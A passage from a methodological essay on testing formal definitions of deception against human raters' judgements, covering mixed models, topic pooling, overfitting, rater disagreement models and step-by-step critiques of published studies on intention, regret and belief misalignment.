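Ten raters each judged ten vignettes, giving 100 answers. Raters said "yes" in 44 of the 60 answers (73%) where the definition gave "yes", and in 14 of the 40 (35%) where it gave "no". A chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.0001, but it assumes that the answers are independent, which they probably aren't because they share raters and vignettes.

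But the definition gave only ten verdicts, one for each vignette. With a sample of ten, the correlation of 0.50 has a p-value of about 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship between the definition's verdicts and the raters' judgements. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) warned that social psychologists seldom account for variation between stimuli, although their participants usually respond to only a sample of the possible stimuli.

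A mixed model takes both samples into account. For yes-or-no answers, a simple version is

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × verdict + rater effect + story effect

The rater effect is how readily a particular person says "yes", and the story effect is how many "yes" answers a particular story gets regardless of the verdict. The model treats both as random draws from larger populations, so the uncertainty in b reflects the number of stories as well as the number of raters. For matched pairs, the model should also allow the effect of the changed variable to differ between stories.

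Resampling is an alternative to the mixed model, provided that the researcher resamples everything that could have been different. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) measured the correlation between automatic and human scores for summaries, and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the correlation found in new data. When they resampled only the documents, the intervals did so 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. When they also resampled the systems that wrote the summaries, this rose to 82% to 98%. A researcher testing a definition of deception should resample both stories and raters.

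### Pooling topics

A correlation between the definition's values and the raters' answers can come entirely from differences between topics. For example, the definition might return higher values for house sales than for nutrition advice, and raters might say "yes" more often about house sales, even though the values and answers are unrelated within each topic.

| Topic | Definition's outputs | Share of "yes" answers |
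|---|---|---|
| House sales | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Nutrition advice | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 |

The correlation is 0.85 over all eight vignettes but zero within each topic, so the pooled figure may only reflect that raters distrust estate agents more than nutritionists. The researcher should report the correlation within each topic. To test a pooled correlation, the researcher can shuffle the ratings within topics many times and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high as the real one. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) shuffles ratings within tasks in this way.

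Pooling can reverse a comparison between two models. In *One pool, many targets* (2026), the pooled correlations of two models differed by −0.0216. Shuffling the data within each topic should remove any real difference, but an average difference of −0.0242 remained. After subtracting this remaining difference, the model that had seemed slightly worse came out slightly better.

### Fitting and scoring on the same ratings

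Fitting a definition's adjustable weights to the ratings raises its score even when its variables are unrelated to them. Linear regression with k unrelated variables and n vignettes explains k / (n − 1) of the variance on average. Three such variables fitted to ten vignettes would explain 3/9, or a third, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, higher than the fixed definition's 0.50. With 100 vignettes, the correlation would be only about 0.17.

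If there are too few vignettes to hold some back for scoring, the researcher can use cross-validation, which means fitting the weights without one group of vignettes, predicting that group, and repeating this for each group. All the versions of one story must stay in the same group. Otherwise the weights could be fitted to a detail of the house sale in one version, and this could inflate the score on another. The threshold and the calibration curve must also be fitted without the group being predicted. Moving the threshold of the halved definition to 0.3 raised its agreement from 42% to 84%, but the researcher chose 0.3 after seeing the raters' answers.

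### Comparing rival definitions

Suppose two graded definitions correlate with the ratings of the same 60 vignettes at 0.70 and 0.60. Whether the first is really better depends partly on how similar the two definitions are. Mrkvička and Radimský (2026), in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors*, give the standard formula:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √{(N − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / [2(1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂)]}

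Here r₁ and r₂ are the two definitions' correlations with the ratings, r₁₂ is the correlation between the two definitions, and N is the number of vignettes.

| Correlation between the definitions | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 1.68 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 3.49 | 0.001 |

A gap of 0.10 between two definitions' correlations with the raters is stronger evidence when the definitions are nearly the same than when they differ widely, because the chance selection of vignettes affects similar definitions in much the same way. A test that treated the two correlations as independent would not account for this.

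The formula assumes normally distributed data, and outputs with many ties don't fit that assumption. A permutation test doesn't need it. In each round, the researcher tosses a coin for every vignette to decide whether to swap the two definitions' outputs, then recalculates the gap between the correlations. After several thousand rounds, the p-value is roughly the share of rounds with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the definitions use different scales, Mrkvička and Radimský swap ranks instead of raw values. In simulations by Deutsch and colleagues, a similar test detected real differences more often than the formula or the bootstrap.

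To compare two yes-or-no definitions, the researcher can apply a sign test to the vignettes on which the definitions differ. If there are 12 such vignettes and the first definition matches the majority of raters on 9 of them, the p-value is 0.15.

### How many stories and how many raters

Methodologists disagree about how many stories a study needs. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting small effects may take more than 100 stimuli, while Simonsohn thinks that five to ten well-chosen ones are often enough. A large sample lets researchers generalise to stories nobody has tested, whereas Simonsohn wants to be sure that an effect has the cause the researcher claims. A test of a definition needs to do both, so it is best to plan it in two parts.

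The first part uses matched pairs to find faults. Suppose there are six pairs, each told as eight stories. That makes 96 vignettes, and 25 ratings of each come to 2,400. If every rater reads one vignette from each pair, and never the same story twice, the study needs 400 raters. Each half of a pair then has 200 ratings. If the effect of the changed variable varies between stories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the halves is at most about

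√(10²/8 + 50²/200 + 50²/200) = 6.1 points

A 95% confidence interval would therefore extend about 12 points either way, which is narrow enough to detect the effect of Sam's belief but too wide to measure a small effect of wording.

These 96 vignettes contain only 12 different formal cases, too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The second part samples many different cases, with fewer ratings of each. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for an observed correlation of 0.50.

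| Cases | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

With a fixed budget, adding cases is better than adding ratings per case. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But researchers can't estimate the noise ceiling from a single rating per case. Cumlin recommends using at least 50 items with three ratings each for that estimate.

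The number of ratings needed per case also depends on how much raters agree. At the single-rater reliability of 0.53 in the invented data, averaging eight raters would give a reliability of 0.90. If single-rater reliability were 0.25, reaching 0.90 would take 27 raters. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of meaning, it would take about 14 raters per item when people judged items out of context and 25 to 29 when they judged them in context. Raters judge vignettes in context, so ten ratings per case may be too few.

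Accounting for raters' individual habits can further raise the number of raters needed. In simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100 once the model included how each person behaved across items. Giving separate groups of raters separate batches of items also increased the variance, so the survey software should assign vignettes to raters at random instead of in fixed batches.

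A pilot study with a few stories and about 50 raters can replace the assumed figures with rough estimates. The researcher then uses those estimates to simulate the full study many times, runs the planned mixed model on each simulated dataset, and counts how often the model detects a fault like the one in I. If the model detects the fault in fewer than 80% of the simulations, and doubling the number of raters barely helps, the study needs more stories.

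## Handling disagreement among raters

In the invented data, five of the ten raters say that Sam deceived Luca in vignette F, and five say so in vignette G. Suppose that F is the lucky falsehood, in which Luca visits because of Sam's lie and finds a workshop he likes, and G is the disbelieved lie, in which Luca distrusts sellers and stays at home.

When raters split 5–5 on whether a story involves deception, some may have answered carelessly. They may also have pictured different facts, because no story states everything, or they may mean different things by "deceive". *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) reports a similar classification, which separates sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information from subjective differences. The researcher can't tell the cause from the split alone and needs more data to identify it.

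### Careless answers

Suppose all ten raters would answer "no" to G if they read it properly, but each has a 40% chance of clicking at random. Half of the random clicks land on "yes", so each rater says "yes" with probability 0.2, and the chance that five or more do so is about 3%. The same carelessness would also affect the easy vignettes, but the raters were unanimous on A, B and J. If they were that careless, the chance of this would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. General carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for the "yes" answers to G, though raters may have been careless about G alone, for example because it came last.

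Repeat ratings can test whether raters chose their answers on G at random. If all ten had tossed a coin both times, about five would change their answer, and the chance of nine or more repeating it would be about 1%.

Raters are normally somewhat inconsistent, even with their own earlier answers. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts came from four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and earlier raters had disagreed about every text. People repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. The two-week gap makes it harder to answer from memory. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also reversed the order of the two texts people were comparing.

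A repeat rate like 74% can arise in different ways. If every rater had a settled answer but gave the other one by mistake 15% of the time, they would repeat themselves in 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of cases. The rate would also be 75% if half the raters were certain and the other half guessed. The researcher therefore has to look at which raters change their answers, and on which cases. Raters who change their answers on A and J as well as G are probably careless, while those who change on G but not on A or J probably find G hard.

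Raters can also review their own reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's explanations without knowing who had written them. They no longer accepted 221 of their own 1,933 explanations. Removing the labels attached to these 221 explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so some of the original disagreement was error by the raters' own standards. Keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three people accepted raised alpha to 0.69. However, this filter removes unpopular answers, so it would tend to raise agreement even if none of them were mistakes.

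If raters repeat their answers when asked again, that is evidence against carelessness, but it doesn't show that they have different concepts of deception, because someone can misread a story the same way twice. Abercrombie and colleagues suggested that stable disagreement reflects different points of view, while unstable disagreement reflects ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. When two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, their labels weren't significantly related to agreement between raters or to raters' agreement with their own earlier answers. This was a weak test, because the experts also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

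### Different pictures of the facts

Suppose the raters gave these answers when asked what Luca believed after Sam spoke in G:

| Luca's belief, according to the rater | Said Sam deceived him | Said he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| A garage became more likely | 4 | 0 |
| No change | 1 | 5 |

Nine of the ten answers fit the rule that Sam deceives Luca if he moves Luca's belief away from the truth. These raters seem to share a concept of deception but to have judged different cases. If all ten had reported no change in Luca's belief, differing views about his belief couldn't explain why they disagreed.

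Raters may adjust their account of the facts to suit their verdict, so the researcher should also run an experiment. One group of 100 new raters reads the original story, and another reads a version that adds the sentence "When Sam had finished, Luca still thought a garage was as likely as not." If the share of "yes" answers is 50% for the original and 15% for the new version, unclear wording caused most of the split. If it is about 50% for both, something else caused the split.

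Unclear stories are hard to spot from their surface features. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the labels from *VariErr NLI*. They found that sentence length and word overlap barely predicted whether a rater would depart from the consensus, while ambiguity multiplied the odds by about nine. But they derived their measure of ambiguity from the raters' answers, so part of that relationship is automatic.

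### Two concepts of deceiving

Suppose half the raters use an attempt concept: Sam deceives Luca if he tells Luca something he knows is false, or suggests it. The other half use a loss concept: Sam deceives Luca if he knowingly lets Luca lose out through a false belief. Both groups say "yes" to the believed lie and "no" to the honest mistake. In F and G, Sam lies but Luca loses nothing, so only the attempt group says "yes".

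If the answers to F and G were unrelated, the chance of the same five people saying "yes" to both would be 1 in 252. A perfect match is therefore good evidence of a stable difference between people. But those five people might say "yes" to anything doubtful. To rule this out, the researcher needs a vignette on which the two concepts give the opposite answers. In a new vignette, K, Luca already expects a garage, and Sam knows this but says nothing. Luca visits and loses an afternoon.

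| Rater | F: lucky falsehood | G: disbelieved lie | K: silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt concept | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss concept | No | No | Yes |
| Tends to say "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With more vignettes, a program can look for groups of raters that nobody predicted. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) measures how often each pair of raters agrees and then clusters the raters who agree most. Clustering programs can return groups even when the answers are random, so the researcher should find the groups using half of the vignettes and test them on the rest. If the attempt group says "yes" to 90% of the disbelieved lies in the test vignettes and the loss group to 10%, the groups are real. If both say "yes" to about 50%, the program has probably found a chance pattern.

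### Reducing the answers to a single label

Majority vote works well when most raters are accurate and about equally so, according to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023). It gives no answer for F and G, which are tied. Another person could break the tie, which *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists as a common practice, but that person's concept of deceiving would then decide the label.

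**Discussion to consensus.** Raters explain their answers to each other until they agree. This is useful for questions about what the story states, such as whether Sam saw the floor plan. For the main question, though, a persuasive rater could win over raters who use the word differently, and the final label would hide that difference.

**Weighting by estimated accuracy.** *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often each observer makes errors in patient records when the patient's true answer is unknown. The method can outperform majority voting when raters make different kinds of errors, but it assumes that every item has one true answer.

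To see the effect of this assumption, suppose five attempt raters and five loss raters judge 20 vignettes without error. All ten raters say "yes" to five vignettes and "no" to ten. On the other five, which resemble F and G, only the attempt raters say "yes".

1. The method starts with the share of "yes" answers as the probability that the true answer is "yes". This is 0.5 for each contested vignette, so the 20 vignettes count as 7.5 true "yes" cases and 12.5 true "no" cases.
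2. It estimates each rater's error rates. An attempt rater says "yes" to 2.5 of the 12.5 "no" cases, a false alarm rate of 0.2. A loss rater says "no" to 2.5 of the 7.5 "yes" cases, a miss rate of 1/3. Neither makes the other kind of error.
3. It recalculates the probability of "yes" for each contested vignette, taking into account that 7.5 of the 20 cases (0.375) count as "yes":

P(yes) = 0.375 × (1/3)⁵ / [0.375 × (1/3)⁵ + 0.625 × 0.2⁵] = 0.89

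4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers settle, by which time the probability is almost 1.

The method has turned an even split into a near-certain "yes", and it estimates that the loss raters miss half of all deceptions. It favours "yes" only because the set has more clear "no" vignettes than clear "yes" ones. If those numbers were reversed, it would settle on "no". *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable raters rather than to ambiguous items. A later model, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item but still assumes one true answer.

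### Models that allow several concepts

A latent-class model assumes that each rater belongs to one of several unobserved groups, and that each group has its own probability of saying "yes" to each vignette. The program that fits the model starts with a guess about who belongs to which group, calculates each group's probabilities from that guess, uses those probabilities to update the guess, and repeats.

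Suppose that the attempt group says "yes" to F, G and K with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss group with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A third group answers at random. If the groups are equally large, the chance that a rater who answers "yes", "yes" and "no" has the attempt concept is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³ + 0.5³) = 0.85

A rater who answers "yes", "no" and "yes" fits neither concept well, and has a 58% chance of belonging to the random group. The model can therefore separate careless raters from a minority who hold a different concept, though doing this reliably takes more than three answers from each person.

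Adding groups to such a model never worsens its fit to the existing answers, so the researcher should choose the number of groups that best predicts answers that weren't used to fit it. The groups may differ in something other than their concepts. For example, if one group consists of people who thought that Luca half believed Sam, the story needs rewriting.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) present *NUTMEG*, a model that assumes each group of raters has one true answer, plus some careless answers. The researcher has to assign each rater to a group. They tested it on 150 simulated raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other. As the groups disagreed more, models that assumed a single truth got the smaller group's answers wrong more often, while *NUTMEG* recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each rater was also correlated better with the true values (0.81, compared with 0.58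 for a similar single-truth model). But the simulated data followed the model's assumption that people in a group share one answer. Real raters might not, and nobody knows in advance whether concepts of deception vary with age, nationality or anything else a survey records.

### Scoring a definition against all the answers

The researcher can also keep the whole distribution of answers as the label, so that G is labelled 50% "yes" and 50% "no". *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) did this for medical sentences and found that the overall pattern of answers settled at about 15 raters per sentence. Measuring the share of "yes" answers for a single vignette takes more raters than that.

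To score a definition against a distribution of yes-or-no answers, the researcher can use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares:

distance = |predicted "yes" − actual "yes"| + |predicted "no" − actual "no"|

A "yes" verdict predicts 100% "yes". A graded definition, once calibrated, can predict a share such as 60%.

| Vignette | Actual "yes" | Verdict "yes" | Verdict "no" | Graded output 0.6 |
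|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| G | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

For a yes-or-no definition, the distance is twice the share of raters who disagree with the verdict. The definition that agreed with 70% of the answers to A to J therefore has an average distance of 0.60. The measure is more useful for graded definitions, because they can achieve a low distance by correctly predicting that a case will divide people. Because of sampling error, even a definition that correctly returned 0.5 for a case that divides the population evenly would have an average distance of about 0.25 with ten raters and 0.08 with a hundred.

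*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) used this distance instead of cross-entropy, which earlier research had found to behave counterintuitively. Cross-entropy is especially unsuitable for yes-or-no verdicts, because a definition that predicts 100% "yes" gets an infinite penalty if one rater says "no".

For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the answers would have to move along the scale to match the prediction. Suppose half the raters say Sam deceived Luca "not at all" (1) and half say "completely" (5). A definition that returns 3 matches the average exactly, but every answer would have to move two points, so the distance is 2. Any other single value from 1 to 5 gives the same distance. A definition that returns only one value per case can't describe a split like this.

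### Noise or information

Those who treat disagreement as noise can argue that a definition shouldn't have to predict people's mistakes. If every answer counts as somebody's valid view, almost any verdict has some support, so a definition can't easily fail. Ivey and colleagues accept that groups can genuinely disagree, but they warn that methods which learn from every answer probably give too much weight to mistakes.

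Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement among raters is a signal, because it can reveal that a sentence is vague or that a rater is doing poor work. They found that more precise guidelines increased agreement without improving the data, because the guidelines forced raters into choices they might not think were right. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call the practice of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

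The strongest argument against reducing raters' judgements to a single label is that the label can suggest agreement that doesn't exist. If half of a population consistently applies "deceive" to failed attempts and half doesn't, there is no single ordinary verdict on a lie that the listener disbelieves, however carefully the researcher calculates one.

A series of competitions called "Learning with Disagreements" gives some evidence about how much of the variation is predictable. The 2021 edition had only one clearly subjective task, judging humour, while *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) used only subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language. In the 2025 edition, 15 teams predicted either the distribution of answers or each person's own answer, for tasks that included sarcasm and irony. The three best systems all predicted individuals first and built the distributions from those predictions,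 which suggests that the disagreement wasn't pure noise, since knowing who had answered wouldn't help to predict noise. The winning system gained a lot from people's earlier answers and almost nothing from their demographic details.

In the competition to predict 506 people's judgements of irony, only the winning system did significantly better than always choosing the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9% compared with 31.6%. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether the systems could predict new people's judgements.

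Whether disagreement looks like noise also depends on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in log-odds). When they counted only answers that raters later rejected themselves, nearly all the variation was between raters (1.19, against 0.05 for items). These figures are rough because there were only four raters, but they show why a researcher shouldn't assume an item has one true answer before checking whether it has several.

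Plank, like Aroyo and Welty, accepts that some answers are mistakes, so the practical question is how much of each disagreement is due to error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that this judgement should depend on the task, and that subjective tasks should rely on concepts most people understand but can't define precisely. Deception is such a concept, so a test of a definition should start from the full distribution of answers and treat answers as errors only when repeat ratings or comprehension checks give a reason to.

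### Deciding what to do with a contested case

The researcher should **drop a story** if it failed, meaning that readers couldn't recover a fact the definition needs or that clearer wording removed the split. The researcher should replace it with the clearer version to keep the case, and should decide without looking at the definition's verdict. Dropping F and G merely because raters disagree would raise the definition's agreement with them from 70% to 75% without any change to the definition.

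If raters agree on the facts of a case but remain divided over whether it is deception, and the division follows no stable pattern, the case may be borderline and should be reported separately. It is not evidence for or against a yes-or-no verdict, but a graded definition should give it a value near the middle of the scale.

If the same raters divide in the same way across several stories, each group should be scored separately. The table compares the two invented groups with three definitions. In story K, Sam's silence doesn't change Luca's belief, so misalignment and regret are both zero. But under the intention-based definition by Ward and colleagues, the silence is deception, because Sam kept quiet to get the visit and Luca acted on a false belief.

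| Case | Attempt group | Loss group | Intention-based definition | Belief misalignment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: lucky falsehood | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| G: disbelieved lie | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| K: silence | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No definition matches either group in all three cases. Belief misalignment comes closest for the attempt group, and regret and the intention-based definition come closest for the loss group, each matching in two of the three. Without K, regret would seem to match the loss group perfectly.

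A researcher looking for people who agree with a definition will usually find some. If 100 people answered five contested vignettes at random, about three would match the definition's verdicts on all five. The researcher therefore has to identify the groups without using the definition, then confirm them with new raters. If a definition passes, the researcher should report the group's size, for example by saying that the definition matches the concept used by about half of the adults surveyed.

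### What to publish

Plank urges researchers to release each rater's answers, even if only for part of the data. For a test of a definition, the published data should have one row for each answer, with a code for the rater and one for the vignette. It should also include:

- the exact wording of the story and questions, and the order in which each rater saw them;
- repeat answers, reports of the facts, written explanations and completion times;
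- the answers the researcher excluded, and the reason for each exclusion;
- the contested cases the researcher dropped or rewrote, with the original answers;
- the method used to find groups, and how well those groups predicted new answers.

If a researcher publishes each rater's answers, others can calculate a majority vote, fit a model that assumes one true answer or several, or score a new definition. If the researcher publishes only the majority label, they can't tell which cases were ties. Raters need to consent to having their individual answers published, and the researcher should remove names and any combination of age, nationality and occupation that could identify someone.

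## Three published tests, checked step by step

Readers can apply the methods described so far to three published studies, which give enough detail to redo some of the arithmetic. One tests a definition of intention, which many definitions of deception need. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, test regret and belief misalignment.

### A definition of intention, worked through on a railway track

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, wanted to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. They draw a decision as an influence diagram, which has nodes for choices, states of the world and payoffs, and they assume that the agent follows the plan with the highest expected payoff. The agent intends a set of outcomes if

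- removing those outcomes from the diagram would change the best plan, and
- removing any smaller part of the set would not.

Their main example is the runaway train from the study by Levine and colleagues. Hank can throw a switch that saves five people on the main track and kills one on the side track. Saving the five is worth 5 to him, and the death of the one is worth −1. The diagram also gives any action a small penalty, say 0.1, so that he does nothing unless he has a reason to act.

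| Diagram | Value of throwing the switch | Value of doing nothing | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 | 0 | Throw |
| Without the one person | 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 0 | Throw |
| Without the five people | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 | 0 | Do nothing |

Hank would throw the switch even if the one person weren't there, so under this definition the death is a side effect. He would not throw it if the five weren't there, so he intends to save them.

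In the "loop track" case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the train will still kill the five unless it hits a man on the loop and stops. Without the collision, throwing the switch saves nobody, so Hank intends the collision. He doesn't intend the man's death, because the plan would work just as well if the man survived.

Sam's lie to Luca resembles the loop track. If Luca's false belief were removed from the diagram, claiming a garage would no longer lead to a visit, and Sam would have no reason to claim one. He therefore intends the false belief as a means to the visit. Luca's wasted afternoon is a side effect, because Sam's plan doesn't depend on it. So this definition can supply the clause in the traditional account that requires the speaker to intend a false belief.

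An outcome can be intended even if it is unlikely. The definition is based on the outcome for which payoff multiplied by probability is highest, so Sam can intend a visit even if he has only a 5% chance of persuading Luca. Criminal law has a similar rule. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he still counts as having intended to.

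### What 100 people said about Hank

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk and used 11 versions of the side-track story. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. In the results they report, Hank always throws the switch. Participants answered yes or no to three questions: whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it "in order to" kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated on a slider whether Hank thought all lives matter equally or only loved ones do.

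In every version, more people said that Hank acted to save than said he acted to kill. They were most likely to say that he acted to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was on the side track. The researchers' model correlated with the average answers at 0.97.

This is a very high correlation, but most of the model's predictions don't depend on the new definition. If Hank wants nobody to die, the deaths on the side track are a side effect whether he kills one person or five. To predict answers that vary between stories, the researchers added an observer who doesn't know what Hank wants. The observer starts with a 10% probability that Hank wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, the observer assigns a 5% probability for each track that he wants the people on it dead. The observer also assigns a 55% probability that he follows a norm of valuing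 loved ones more, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers. The value Hank places on each track also varies at random. After seeing him throw the switch, the observer updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

The table shows what the published settings imply when everyone on the tracks is a stranger. The calculation treats the random variation as exponentially distributed, with the same mean for both tracks, and leaves out the small penalty for acting.

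| Prediction | Saves five, kills one | Saves one, kills five |
|---|---|---|
| He intended to kill, if he certainly wants nobody dead | 0% | 0% |
| He intended to kill, according to the observer | 8% | 49% |
| Permissible, judging by intention alone | 82% | 21% |
| Permissible, judging by lives saved and lost alone | 77% | 23% |

The rise from 8% to 49% comes from the observer's doubts about Hank's wishes. A well-meaning Hank would kill five to save one only if the random variation made the one matter more to him than the five, which happens one time in six. Throwing the switch is therefore evidence that he wanted people dead. A much simpler definition, that Hank intends whatever he both wants and brings about, would give the same predictions in all 11 versions. The two definitions differ on the loop track, where Hank needs a collision that he doesn't want for its own sake, but the experiment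 didn't include that case.

For the loop track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier findings that people consider throwing the switch less permissible there than on the side track. Those findings fit their definition, but people could make that judgement for reasons other than intention. A direct test would compare a side-track case and a loop-track case with the same number of people on each track, and ask whether Hank meant the train to hit the man.

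The last two rows of the table are also nearly the same, so the stories about strangers can't show whether intention affects permissibility. The stories about the brother are more useful because people were less willing to permit killing a brother than a stranger, even though the same number of people die in both cases.

The wording of the question also favours the definition. Ashton explains that in criminal law, people can "obliquely" intend a side effect if they know it is virtually certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers, although their deaths are not his purpose. On this wider definition, Hank intends to kill the man on the side track. But a participant who accepted it would still deny that Hank threw the switch "in order to" kill, because that phrase refers to his purpose. If the question asked whether Hank killed the man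 intentionally, the answer could depend on which definition the participant accepted.

Fitting alone is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.97. The model has nine adjustable numbers: four for the observer, one for how much weight permissibility gives to intention, and four that convert intentions and lives into permissibility. The graphs show 39 averages, 11 for each of the three yes-or-no questions and 6 for the slider. Nine unrelated variables in a linear regression on 39 points would typically produce a correlation of about 0.49. A version of the model with only three of its five main settings still reached 0.95.

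Pooling the questions may have raised the correlation more. People said "yes" to saving more often than to killing in every version, so even a model that predicted only this difference would correlate with the pooled answers. The researchers give a single overall correlation and don't describe a test on held-back stories. They could have used the stories with two people on one track and five on the other for such a test, but they left them out.

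### Regret in three situations

In the 2024 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 50 people each rated, from 1 to 5, ten randomly chosen interactions in each of three situations: a house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between colleagues. The table shows how well different measures correlated with these ratings. The language model GPT-4 rated the same interactions for comparison.

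| Situation | Regret from payoffs | Regret from beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Two other language models, LLaMa and Google Bard, did worse than GPT-4 in every situation, with correlations of at most 0.11.

The printed formula for regret has its two terms in the wrong order, so it gives −6 for Sam's lie instead of 6, which would classify Sam as altruistic. This is probably just a misprint.

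The correlations can't confirm that. The researchers used regression to learn how much weight to give regret, and if a variable has the wrong sign, regression gives it a negative weight, which leaves the predictions and their correlation with the ratings unchanged. The columns for the separate kinds of regret are also labelled "learned". If the researchers fitted those in the same way, even a measure that fell as the ratings rose would show a positive correlation. Publishing the weights with their signs would settle the matter.

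**The number of weights.** The paper also doesn't say how many weights the regression used. If it combined just two numbers, and these were uncorrelated, the combined correlation for nutrition would be

√(0.17² + 0.25²) = 0.30

The reported figure is 0.37. Two correlated numbers can produce this, but so can a regression with more weights, such as one for each fact about nutrition. With 500 ratings per situation, even ten useless extra weights would explain only about 2% of the variance. That is negligible next to the 49% that the combination explains for the house sale, but less so next to the 14% it explains for nutrition. Only a test on held-back interactions would remove the doubt.

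**One rating per interaction.** The 50 people gave 1,500 ratings of what the paper describes as 1,500 interactions, so each interaction apparently got one rating. The noise ceiling is therefore the square root of one rater's reliability. For the house sale, a correlation of 0.70 suggests this reliability was at least about 0.49. For nutrition, the reliability could be almost anything. If it was 0.25, the ceiling was 0.50 and the definition reached about three quarters of it. If it was 0.60, the ceiling was 0.77 and the definition reached less than half. The paper reports no reliability, and nobody can calculate it from single ratings. If two people had rated each of 250 interactions per situation, the researchers could have estimated it with the same number of ratings.

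The comparison with language models is weak because their ratings were not fitted to the human answers. The most informative comparison would have been with a rule that counts false statements, which the researchers added in 2025.

Regret based on beliefs did better than the other kind in all three situations. It explains 45% of the variance in ratings of the house sale, but only 6% for nutrition and 14% for small talk. This is fairly good evidence that changes in a listener's beliefs are related to how deceptive people find a house seller, and much weaker evidence for the other two situations.

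### Belief misalignment in 60 dialogues

The 60 dialogues in the 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues come from four tasks, 15 from each. Two of the tasks are the house sale and the nutrition advice. In the third, a charity worker asks for a donation, and in the fourth, two players in a game called Deal or No Deal divide up books, hats and balls that each of them values differently. The researchers recruited the 20 raters through CloudResearch Connect, a survey platform, and compared their scores from 1 to 5 with five measures that a language model calculated from the dialogue.

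| Measure | What it records | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.788 |
| "Deceptive regret" | How far the listener's beliefs move in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages judged false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of the messages, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

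The 0.738 is not evidence about the regret measure from 2024, despite the similar name. Neither study tests that measure on the same dialogues as belief misalignment.

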